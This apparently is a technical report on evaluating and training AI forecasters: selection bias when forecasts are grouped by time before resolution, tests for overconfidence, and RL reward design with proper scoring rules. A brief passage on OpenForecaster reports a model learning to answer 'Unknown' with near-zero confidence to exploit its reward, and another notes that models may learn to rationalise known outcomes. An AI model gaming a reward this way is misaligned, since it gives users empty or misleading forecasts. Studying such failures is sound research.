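Researchers often assess how good forecasts were a day or a month before a question resolved. On questions with deadlines, selecting forecasts by how long before resolution they were made makes calibrated forecasts look biased.

Take the earlier set of 1,000 questions, each with a 30% chance of a Yes over 90 days, and consider only the forecast made the day before each question resolves. For the 700 that end in No, that is the day before the deadline, so the forecast is 0.4%. For those that end in Yes, it ranges from 0.4% to 30%, depending on how early the event happens. About 297 of the forecasts are above 0.4%, and they average 17%. All of them are followed by a Yes, so the forecaster looks badly underconfident, even though each forecast was right when it was made.

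The table compares this way of grouping forecasts with grouping them by days left to the deadline.

| Days | Average forecast this long before resolution | Share that resolved Yes | Forecast this long before the deadline | Share that resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 30.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 13.4% | 21.5% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 60 | 21.7% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 90 | 30.0% | 0.4% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

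When we group forecasts by days before resolution, the same perfect forecaster's probabilities look far too low one day before and far too high 90 days before. For example, only a question that stayed open for at least 60 days can have a forecast from 60 days before it resolved, and most questions that stay open that long resolve No. Grouping forecasts by days before the deadline removes the error, because each row then includes every question still open at that point, regardless of when or how it later resolved.

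Hoga and Lehmann give this as a reason not to estimate the size of a bias by grouping questions by how long the event took. Rethink Priorities reported that forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, overestimated the chance of Yes, and that the effect seemed to grow with the time to resolution. If that time was measured to when each question actually resolved, a perfect forecaster would show the same trend. The overestimation may well be real, but the trend is weak evidence for it.

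*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares prices three days after a market opened, at its midpoint and three days before it resolved. It finds that early prices were too high. The early snapshot is fair because traders knew at the time how long the market had been open. The late snapshot has the problem shown in the table, and so does the midpoint if it means halfway through a market's actual life. In the 90-day example, every question that resolved No would have a midpoint forecast of 16.3%, and every question with a higher midpoint forecast would resolve Yes.

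The same confusion can affect the choice of a baseline. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* considers comparing the crowd with a forecast that falls steadily to zero, but rejects the idea partly because 34% of questions had resolved Yes. As the 90-day example showed, many questions can resolve Yes even when the forecast falls steadily.

### How much the timing moves a score

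Metaculus' public track record lets readers score the crowd's forecasts at resolution, at close or over all times. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, the crowd's Brier score was 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 over all times. It was 0.145 a year before resolution, but only 334 questions had a forecast that early, compared with 1,710 at resolution.

Forecasts don't automatically improve as resolution approaches. In the 90-day example, the honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.210 on the opening day and 0.209 on the day before resolution, because the events come without warning. The crowd probably scores better at resolution because evidence arrived beforehand, including news that broke before a moderator settled the question.

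For questions about AI, the crowd scored 0.198 at resolution and 0.237 over all times. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. When someone called this record "near chance", Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a subset, and that the score on all 64 of its AI questions was 0.207. Its staff also simulated outcomes, treating the crowd's average forecast on each question as the true probability. The simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score was not evidence of miscalibration.

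Simulation is a good check, but a forecast averaged over a question's life is the wrong input for deadline questions. In the 90-day example, every question that resolves No has an average of about 16%, and every question with a higher average resolves Yes.

### Testing for overconfidence near a deadline

Claims of overconfidence near resolution often concern forecasts of a few percent, where events are rare. A fair test could work like this:

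1. Choose a collection date and keep every question whose scheduled deadline fell before it, allowing a few weeks for late resolutions.
2. Choose checkpoints before looking at the answers, such as 30, 10 and 3 days before the deadline. At each one, take the standing forecast on every question still open.
3. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and count each question only once at each checkpoint.
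4. Recheck by hand every Yes that followed a very low forecast, and a sample of the No answers.
5. Simulate event dates for an honest forecaster and put them through the same steps. If that forecaster looks biased, the method is at fault.

Suppose a forecaster says 1% and we want to know whether the true rate is 3%. On 300 independent questions, we expect 3 events if the forecaster is right and 9 if the rate is 3%. If we treat seven or more events as overconfidence, we wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster 3.3% of the time and detect the overconfident one 80% of the time. To have 300 questions still open when the honest forecast reaches 1%, we need to start with about 425 questions like those in the 90-day example.

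Wrong answers in the data could produce that whole gap. When an expert rechecked 100 of the automated resolutions for Bosse and colleagues, two had Yes and No the wrong way round. If 2% of answers flip in each direction, events with a true chance of 1% appear to happen 3% of the time:

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0296

Paleka and colleagues show that such errors also reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 2% of answers are wrong, a forecaster who keeps every forecast between 3.8% and 96.2% gets a better expected log score than one who reports the true probabilities.

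The 300 questions also have to be independent, which is difficult when many depend on the same war or election. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a series of later flips favors heads or tails by two to one. A forecaster who says 50% for heads every time gets a log score of −0.69 per flip. One who guesses that the flips favor heads and says two thirds every time expects −0.64 per flip if the guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. In a long series, a forecaster who guessed correctly will probably beat the one who said 50%, so the top system on a benchmark may just be overconfident and lucky. Over many series, each with its own hidden coin, the forecaster who guesses averages −0.75 and loses to the one who says 50%. Testers therefore need several separate periods, each with a new starting date.

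## Training experiments that reward the model on the outcome itself

Researchers can use resolved questions to train a forecasting model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For a forecasting model, the task is a question about something that happened after its training data ends. The simplest reward is a proper score that compares the stated probability with the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Most of the experiments below use group-relative training, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems under the name GRPO.

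### From one outcome to an update

The method has four steps:

1. The model receives a question, usually with news from before some date, and answers it several times. Each attempt is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so each has its own reasoning and its own final probability.
2. The trainer scores every rollout against the outcome, for example with the negative Brier score.
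3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update makes the text of rollouts with positive advantages more likely, and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and the model says 20% in one rollout and 40% in another. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64 and −0.36, their average is −0.50, and the correct forecast of 40% has an advantage of +0.14. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.16, and the correct forecast has an advantage of −0.06. Its expected advantage is

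0.4 × 0.14 − 0.6 × 0.06 = +0.02

The correct forecast loses six times in ten, but its gains are larger than its losses, so the updates favor it over many questions. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the average over G rollouts never changes the direction of the expected update and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that every question produces updates of a similar size. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.14 after a Yes and 0.06 after a No. The correct forecast's advantage becomes +1 or −1, and its expected value is

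0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

Training now pushes the model away from 40% and towards 20%, even though the Brier score is strictly proper.

This is a two-rollout illustration, and with only two rollouts the division turns the comparison into a simple vote: the higher forecast wins after a Yes and the lower one after a No. Larger groups keep more information about the size of each error, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the distortion remains. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of the group's rewards after a Yes, and σ₀ the same after a No. In a large group, the update is approximately the one that an undistorted score would produce if the true chance t were

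(t/σ₁) / (t/σ₁ + (1 − t)/σ₀)

This is the formula for a score whose weight depends on the outcome. A daily average divided by the number of days a question actually ran has the same fault. If the rollouts cluster tightly around one forecast and the score is smooth and strictly proper, the update moves the model towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds of its current forecast. A model that already gives the correct forecast of 30% (odds of 3 to 7) is therefore trained as if the chance were 15.5% (odds of 9 to 49). The target falls as the forecasts fall, so for any event with a chance below 50%, a model that starts below 50% keeps moving towards zero.

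This problem is severe for deadline questions because their honest forecasts stay near zero for so long. Suppose two rollouts give forecasts of 4% and 1% with ten days left, and the true chance is 4%. After a No, the 1% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.0015. After a Yes, the 4% forecast is better by 0.0585, a margin 39 times as large. Only that rare, large reward keeps the model's forecasts from drifting down to zero. The division makes the two margins equal in size, and since the answer is No 96% of the time, the correct forecast has an expected advantage of −0.92.

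Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on an artificial task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own frequency of Yes. Their minimal model could choose any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division, it ended up at 1% for every category with a frequency below 50% and at 99% for every category above 50%. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

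Both experiments used the log score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages without training a model, and found a similar bias. Ye and colleagues later trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on real forecasting questions, using each score as the reward with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made the Brier and log scores worse as training went on, and the forecasts became too extreme. It hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

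### The 14B model

The first of these forecasting experiments to drop the division predates Bereket and Leskovec's explanation. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. The model received recent news headlines as input and the negative Brier score as its reward. It went through the questions only once, in chronological order, because it would already have learned the answers by a second pass.

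With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event that day, the model reasoned that this was extremely unlikely and answered 0.000.

Those percentages alone don't show which model was better calibrated. The researchers drew each forecast date at random between a question's opening and its scheduled close. If every question were like the 90-day example with a 30% chance, an honest forecaster would give less than 10% on about a quarter of the questions still open on those dates. A model that almost never goes below 10% could be forecasting too high near deadlines. The forecasts of exactly zero are stronger evidence of a fault, because the model gave them for events it had described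 as merely unlikely.

Removing the division also made training less stable. Some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both when they scaled up to 110,000 questions, most of them machine-written. They also tried ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned baseline and does not divide. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions, and its ReMax row uses seven forecasts per question, combined into one.

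| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes thus let a small model outperform o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, though the market still did much better than both. The test set included only questions whose scheduled close had already passed, so questions that resolved Yes early are not overrepresented in these figures.

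### Five proper rules, one model

Every strictly proper score has the same best answer, so in theory any of them should work as a reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times, each time with a different scoring rule. The runs were otherwise identical, with 200 training steps, 32 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. They subtracted the group average from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

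The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026. There were 7,076 for training and 965 for testing, and 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes. Some were deadline questions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. Others had fixed dates, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff.

The five rules differ in how much they penalize a small error at each probability. The Brier score penalizes an error of one percentage point equally at every probability. The log score penalizes it 6.5 times as much at 4% as at 50%. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), is nearly three times as sensitive at 50% as near 0% or 100%. The sensitivity of the other two follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) is most sensitive at about 12.5%, and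 Beta(8,8) at 50%.

These shapes matter a great deal in the final weeks of a deadline question. At 4%, Beta(8,8) has about two millionths of the sensitivity it has at 50%, so the reward barely depends on whether the model answers 4% or 1%. The sensitivity of Beta(2,8) falls to zero as the forecast approaches 0%, although its shape looks well suited to rare events. Below about 1.6%, it is less sensitive than a Brier score with the same total sensitivity. In the 90-day example, the honest forecast is below 1.6% for the last four days.

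In the results, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question that resolved No. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
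| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Answering 28.5% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards produced statistically significant improvements in Brier score over the untrained model. Beta(8,8) helped least and left the calibration error almost unchanged. This may be because it is only weakly sensitive at low probabilities, where most of the trained models' forecasts lie, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

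The gaps among the other four are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds, the Brier-trained model's narrow lead disappeared. The log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662, with identical discrimination. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, but one of the three was worse calibrated than the best Brier-trained model.

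The models differed more clearly in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that divides an improvement in Brier score into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The table gives each part's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative figure means that training made that part worse.

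| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

Most of the improvement came from reducing bias. The untrained model gave too many high probabilities, and training lowered many of its forecasts. This helps when only 28.5% of questions resolve Yes, but a model can make much of this correction without learning anything about particular events.

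In the three-seed test, the Brier-trained models again picked up more information, while the log-trained models again had less noise and less bias. Someone who can run a model several times and combine the answers may prefer the Brier reward, because combining reduces noise. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

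The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the researchers did not tune the learning rate for each scoring rule. Average answer length ranged from 363 tokens (word fragments) under the spherical reward to 2,692 under Beta(8,8), so the runs also used different amounts of computing power. The results give good reason to avoid Beta(8,8) for rare events, but they don't establish whether log or Brier gives better overall accuracy.

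### Forecasts below 0.1%

To keep the log score finite, Turtel and colleagues treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. The worst possible log score is then about −6.9.

Honest forecasts on deadline questions can fall below that floor. If an event has a 5% chance of happening within 90 days and a constant hazard, its probability on the last day is

1 − 0.95^(1/90) ≈ 0.06%

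After clipping, forecasts of 0.06%, 0.001% and zero all earn the same reward. If all eight rollouts are below 0.1%, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The clipped score is still proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is no longer strictly proper, because other forecasts can tie with it. For an event with a 5% chance over 90 days, the honest forecast is below 0.1% only on the last day, and for one with a 1% chance, it is below 0.1% for the last eight days.

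A different way of clipping rewards forecasts of zero. In one of their tests, Ye and colleagues put the 0.1% floor only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. A forecast of zero and an honest forecast of 0.06% then both score −6.9 after a Yes, but after a No, zero gets a perfect score and 0.06% gets slightly less. Ye and colleagues prove that forecasting zero has the better expected score whenever the true chance is below the floor. The gain is only about 0.0006 here, and they trained their main model on the Brier score without a floor, which avoids the problem.

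Clipping probably did little harm in the five-rule comparison, where the shortest forecasts were for seven days ahead. An event with a 5% chance over 90 days still has a 0.4% chance with seven days left. Clipping would matter more for a model that forecasts every day until the deadline, but even there, removing it would not teach the model much. If all 7,076 training questions had a true chance of 0.06%, only about four would resolve Yes, and a few mistaken labels could outweigh them. Bereket and Leskovec used tighter limits, allowing only forecasts from 1% to 99%, which would affect the last 17 days of the 5% question.

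### Rewarding the right answer and the right confidence

A yes/no question only requires the model to give a probability, but a question such as "Who will be the next chief executive?" requires it to choose an answer and state its confidence in that answer. If the confidence is graded with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

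Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

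As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model should state its honest confidence. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove the same for any proper score with bounded penalties, provided the bonus for a correct answer is large enough.

The ordinary log score doesn't qualify. With a one-point bonus for a correct answer, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if the model reports its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A larger bonus helps in this case, but no finite bonus works for every probability.

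Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. On the standard version of the test, a model rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37, and RLCR reduced this to 0.03. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without it. On six other datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. The experiment shows that models can learn to state calibrated confidence from right-or-wrong feedback, but it did not test whether they can track a falling hazard, because none of the questions concerned future events.

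*OpenForecaster*, a post about the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on questions from news articles, describes a weakness in the reward. Their score had the same values as RLCR's: 0 for zero confidence, +1 for full confidence in a right answer and −1 for full confidence in a wrong one. After training on that score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence 40% of the time. The proof doesn't rule this out in practice, because an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an expected reward only 0.01 higher than "Unknown". Adding another point for a right answer raises the difference to 0.11, and the team found that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

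For yes/no questions, the team used the Brier score alone. A question about whether something will happen by a given date already names the event, so the model can't get a good score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

### When outcomes taught a model nothing

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) had much less success with outcome rewards. Its models read old versions of Wikipedia articles and forecast resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, but they settled on 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to noise, since a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, and got better results by training on market prices.

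Levy's thesis also tested the effect of noise directly, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a probability. One model received a reward for being close to the answer. A second was trained only on a random Yes or No drawn with that probability, and a third received a reward only for correct formatting. After 512 problems, the first model gave the original answer about 75% of the time. The model trained on random outcomes did so about 65% of the time, slightly less often than the model trained only on formatting, which did so roughly 67.5% of the time.

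These experiments used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that this weakens the outcome-based results. The division could well explain the result of the mathematics experiment, where it would have pushed correct answers such as 30 towards zero. It doesn't explain the forecasts of 50%, because it pushes forecasts away from the middle. Noise, too little training or trouble with the Wikipedia tool are more likely causes. The larger experiments show that outcome rewards can work, since their models improved after training without the division on thousands of equally noisy outcomes.

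### Ten thousand questions with deadlines

The experiment closest to this report's subject comes from Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters. Mantic described it in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post on the website of Thinking Machines, whose service Mantic used for training. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", using the Brier score and not dividing by the standard deviation. It found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded.

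Mantic's model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight and a spread of possible dates, and combines them into a curve for when the event will next happen. Software then uses this curve to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. This makes the model consider timing explicitly, and the same curve could supply probabilities for other deadlines.

On questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's average Baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of questions that resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would score 22.3. The trained model slightly outscored the best general-purpose models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research summaries and curve-building tools, training added about 3 points instead of 7.

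The gain may be overstated because the training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament and the six months after it. The model could have learned things from later outcomes that helped it with the test questions. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in 2025 by testing only on forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

The reward also used only one point on each curve. Two curves that both reach 30% by day 90 get the same reward whatever happens, even if one puts nearly all of the risk in the first week and the other puts it in the last. Their forecasts for day 10 would be very different. Scoring the whole curve would distinguish between them, but for events that happened, this would require the date as well as the answer.

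### Training on several dates

Except in AlphaBet, the models in these experiments trained on each question as of a single date. Ye and colleagues instead had GLM-4.5-Air forecast 1,028 resolved Polymarket events on several dates each, for 3,965 event-date pairs in total. On each date, the model could search only for news published by then. Each forecast received its own Brier reward, which the trainer compared only with the rewards of other rollouts for the same event and date. The rewards were summed rather than averaged over dates, so an early resolution didn't introduce the flaw found in some platforms' daily averages.

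The table compares the experiments by how much of a forecast path they covered.

| Experiment | Dates per question | Timing of the forecast | Results by time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | One | Random date between opening and scheduled close | All questions together |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | One | 7 to 90 days ahead | All questions together |
| Damani and colleagues | One | No future event | Not applicable |
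| *OpenForecaster* | One | News up to a month before resolution | All questions together |
| Levy | One | The date attached to the question | All questions together |
| Thinking Machines | One | The date of a stored research summary | All questions together |
| Ye and colleagues | Several | Dates between opening and close | Brier gain in four ranges |

A model could forecast too low a month before the deadline and too high in the last week, yet look calibrated across all questions because the errors cancel out. The single-date experiments therefore show that outcome rewards improve forecasts on average, but not whether the model lowers its forecast at the right speed as a deadline approaches.

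Ye and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same events but with only one date for each. They tested both on 797 combinations of event and date from March to May 2026. Since many of the events had more than two possible answers, they added up the squared errors for all the answers, which gives higher numbers than the Brier scores above. The untrained model scored 0.731, the single-date model 0.668 and the multi-date model 0.626. The advantage of training on several dates was largest far from settlement:

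| Time until settlement | Improvement in Brier score over single-date training |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Grouping forecasts by the number of days before settlement can make a calibrated forecaster look biased, but the comparison here is fair because both models forecast the same events on the same dates. However, the Brier score depends on both calibration and sharpness, so the small gain in the last three days could mean that both models were already forecasting well in that period or that both made the same error.

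It is also unclear why the extra dates helped. The model trained on them may have learned how evidence and probabilities change over time. But the two training runs used the same number of rollouts and updates, so the single-date model saw each of its 1,028 prompts about four times as often and may have memorized more of the answers. Training a third model on 3,965 different events, with one date each, would distinguish between the two explanations.

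## Training experiments that replace the outcome with a smoother target

A reward based on the outcome depends heavily on luck, whether a model trains on one date per question or several. A correct forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Some researchers therefore replace the outcome with an estimate of the probability, such as a historical frequency, a market price or a crowd's forecast.

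### Less noise, but possible bias

Suppose the true chance is 30%, and the trainer compares a forecast of 30% with one of 20%. After a Yes, the correct forecast has the better Brier score by 0.15. After a No, it has the worse score by 0.05. Its average lead is

0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01

but the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times as large. The average lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 independent questions. If the trainer scores both forecasts against a target of 0.30 instead, the correct one leads by 0.01 every time.

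Training on a smoother target only works if the target is accurate. If the target is m and the model's forecast is q, the reward −(q − m)² is highest at q = m, whatever the true chance is. For an event with a 30% chance, a target of 25% trains the model to output 25%. Its expected Brier score then stays 0.0025 worse than if it output 30%, however long it trains.

Outcomes don't have this bias, but it takes many of them to estimate a probability well. When the true rate is 30%, the average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, which falls to 0.0025 at n = 84. A target that is five points off has the same squared error, so it is more accurate than the average outcome when there are fewer than 84 comparable questions. Near a deadline, fewer outcomes are needed to match the target. If the true chance is 4%, about 15 are enough.

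Training can fail even when the noise is removed from the target. A small pilot called *inkling-calibration* used each poker hand's chance of winning, supplied by a solver, as the target, but the model's forecasts were still too close to the average after training.

### Win rates from past football games

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state, at each play of an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball will win. A game is closer to a fixed-date question than a deadline question, but a single play can move the right probability most of the way to 0 or 1. The betting market provides a strong forecast for comparison.

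Rewarding the model on each game's result made its calibration worse. Singh and colleagues give two reasons, one of which is noise. *nflWAR* (2018), which describes a statistical model of the sport, includes a playoff game in which Kansas City led Tennessee 21–3 at halftime. Kansas City's chance of winning peaked at roughly 95% early in the third quarter, but the team lost 22–21. With a reward based on the result, a 0% forecast for Kansas City would score best throughout that game, even when 95% was reasonable. Since every play in a game shares one result, training on more plays from the same game adds little independent evidence.

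The other reason is that rewarding a lucky forecast also reinforces whatever written reasoning came before it. Singh and colleagues found that this made the model's reasoning incoherent. Xu and colleagues describe a related risk, that models may learn to write arguments that explain the known result instead of weighing the evidence available at the time.

Noise alone should slow learning without pushing forecasts in one direction. Turtel and colleagues improved calibration in 2025 using equally noisy outcomes, after they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The football result therefore shows only that an outcome reward can fail.

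The replacement reward works like this:

1. Describe the state of the game, for example by the score, the time left and the position of the ball.
2. Find past games in which a team was in a similar state, and count how often that team won.
3. Use this win rate as the target. If 300 out of 1,000 such teams won, the target is 0.30.
4. Reward the model for a forecast close to the target. The result of the current game plays no part.

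Singh and colleagues also used two methods to avoid training the reasoning directly. In direct prediction, the model gives a number without writing any reasoning. With a gradient mask, the model still writes its reasoning, but the trainer computes the update only from the text of the final forecast. The same weights produce both parts, so the reasoning could still change, but the model kept writing arguments that led to its forecast.

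With direct prediction, the trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without football training. But its Brier score was the same as those of the general-purpose model and a simple table of win rates. The market did slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the others lacked.

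The tie with the table suggests that the model learned little more than to reproduce its target. The general-purpose model had worse calibration but the same Brier score, so it must have been somewhat better at telling winning positions from losing ones. Correcting its calibration might have made it a better forecaster than the trained model.

### The last minutes of a game

A model can be well calibrated over whole games and still make errors near the end. The *nflWAR* model was well calibrated in all four quarters. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) checked published win probabilities for 1,848 NFL games and 8,265 NBA games at 20 evenly spaced points in regulation time. The clear errors were concentrated late in games, in forecasts near 0 or 1. These findings concern different models, but both could be true of the same model, because a check on a whole 15-minute quarter can miss errors in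 its last three minutes.

A table of win rates is also likely to be least reliable near the end of a game. A team that trails by two points with five seconds left will usually win if it is close enough for an easy field goal, but almost never if it is at its own end of the field. A table that groups the two positions gives both the same target, while separating them leaves fewer past games for estimating each one. If the true chance of winning is 4% and the table has 25 such games, there is a 36% chance that none of those teams won, which would make the target zero. A model can average out such errors if it learns from many similar states instead of memorizing each target.

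Targets can be wrong even when the description of the state is good enough. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) examines a cricket model that works backwards from the end of the match, using the balls left, the wickets and the runs needed. A more flexible model with the same three inputs improved the log score by 0.094. Adding whether a batter was settled at the crease did not help. The original model's error was therefore in how it turned the state into a probability. Counting past wins directly, as Singh and colleagues do, needs fewer assumptions but more games.

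### Events with no table

Some deadline questions concern events that happen often enough for a similar table. Suppose that leaders in comparable positions lost office in 12 of 1,000 months. A hazard of 1.2% a month gives a target of

1 − 0.988³ = 3.6%

with three months left, and 1.2% with one month left. A model could learn from such targets how quickly to lower its forecast, which is hard to learn from single outcomes.

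But the model loses reward whenever other evidence moves its forecast away from the table. In the Maduro example, if the table ignored blockades, the model would have lost reward for raising its forecast when Trump ordered one. Adding blockades to the table would leave very few past cases to count. Rewarding the model on the outcome avoids this problem, because any evidence that helps predict the event improves the expected score. The football method therefore suits frequent events with a few measurable causes, but not one-off political crises, where a smoother target has to come from people who have read the news.

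### Learning from a crowd and its disagreements

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct the forecasts of larger ones. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast, then produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

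The training penalty has two parts. The first is the negative log score of the curve's average against the outcome. The second measures how far the curve is from the spread of human forecasts. The model can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the curve should be. For example, Beta(3,2) and Beta(30,20) both average 60%, so they get the same log score whatever happens, although Beta(3,2) is much wider.

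Dai and colleagues used 11,355 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and tested the calibrator on 1,614 of them that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They compared it with two standard corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling adjusts all forecasts using a formula with two fitted parameters, and isotonic regression maps stated probabilities to corrected ones using a fitted step function that never decreases.

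| Forecast | Brier score, Claude Sonnet 4 | Calibration error | Brier score, Qwen3-32B | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model stated it | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.158 | 0.111 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.142 | 0.079 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.137 | 0.040 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.044 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and crowd | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.046 |

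Most of the improvement doesn't require the crowd's forecasts. About 83% of the test questions resolved No, so answering 17% every time would give a Brier score of 0.141, better than either model's original forecasts. Training on the crowd's forecasts as well as the outcomes improved the score by another 0.002 or 0.003 here, about as much as scores vary between training runs. Still, it helped with all seven models that Dai and colleagues tested. In a separate comparison using Claude's forecasts, training on the crowd's forecasts alone gave a score of 0.125, and training on outcomes alone gave 0.127.

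However, the crowd data partly reflect the outcomes. Dai and colleagues used the spread of forecasts across people for Metaculus, but for Polymarket, which supplied 63% of the questions, they used the spread of prices over time, up to the market's close. As the 90-day example showed, the average price over the whole life of a market on a deadline question can reveal the answer, so a model that learns from the whole price history is partly learning from the outcome.

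The calibrator also doesn't account for new information, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation. Its only inputs are the question and the other model's forecast, so if that forecast doesn't change, the correction is the same with 90 days left as with one day left.

### Market prices as targets

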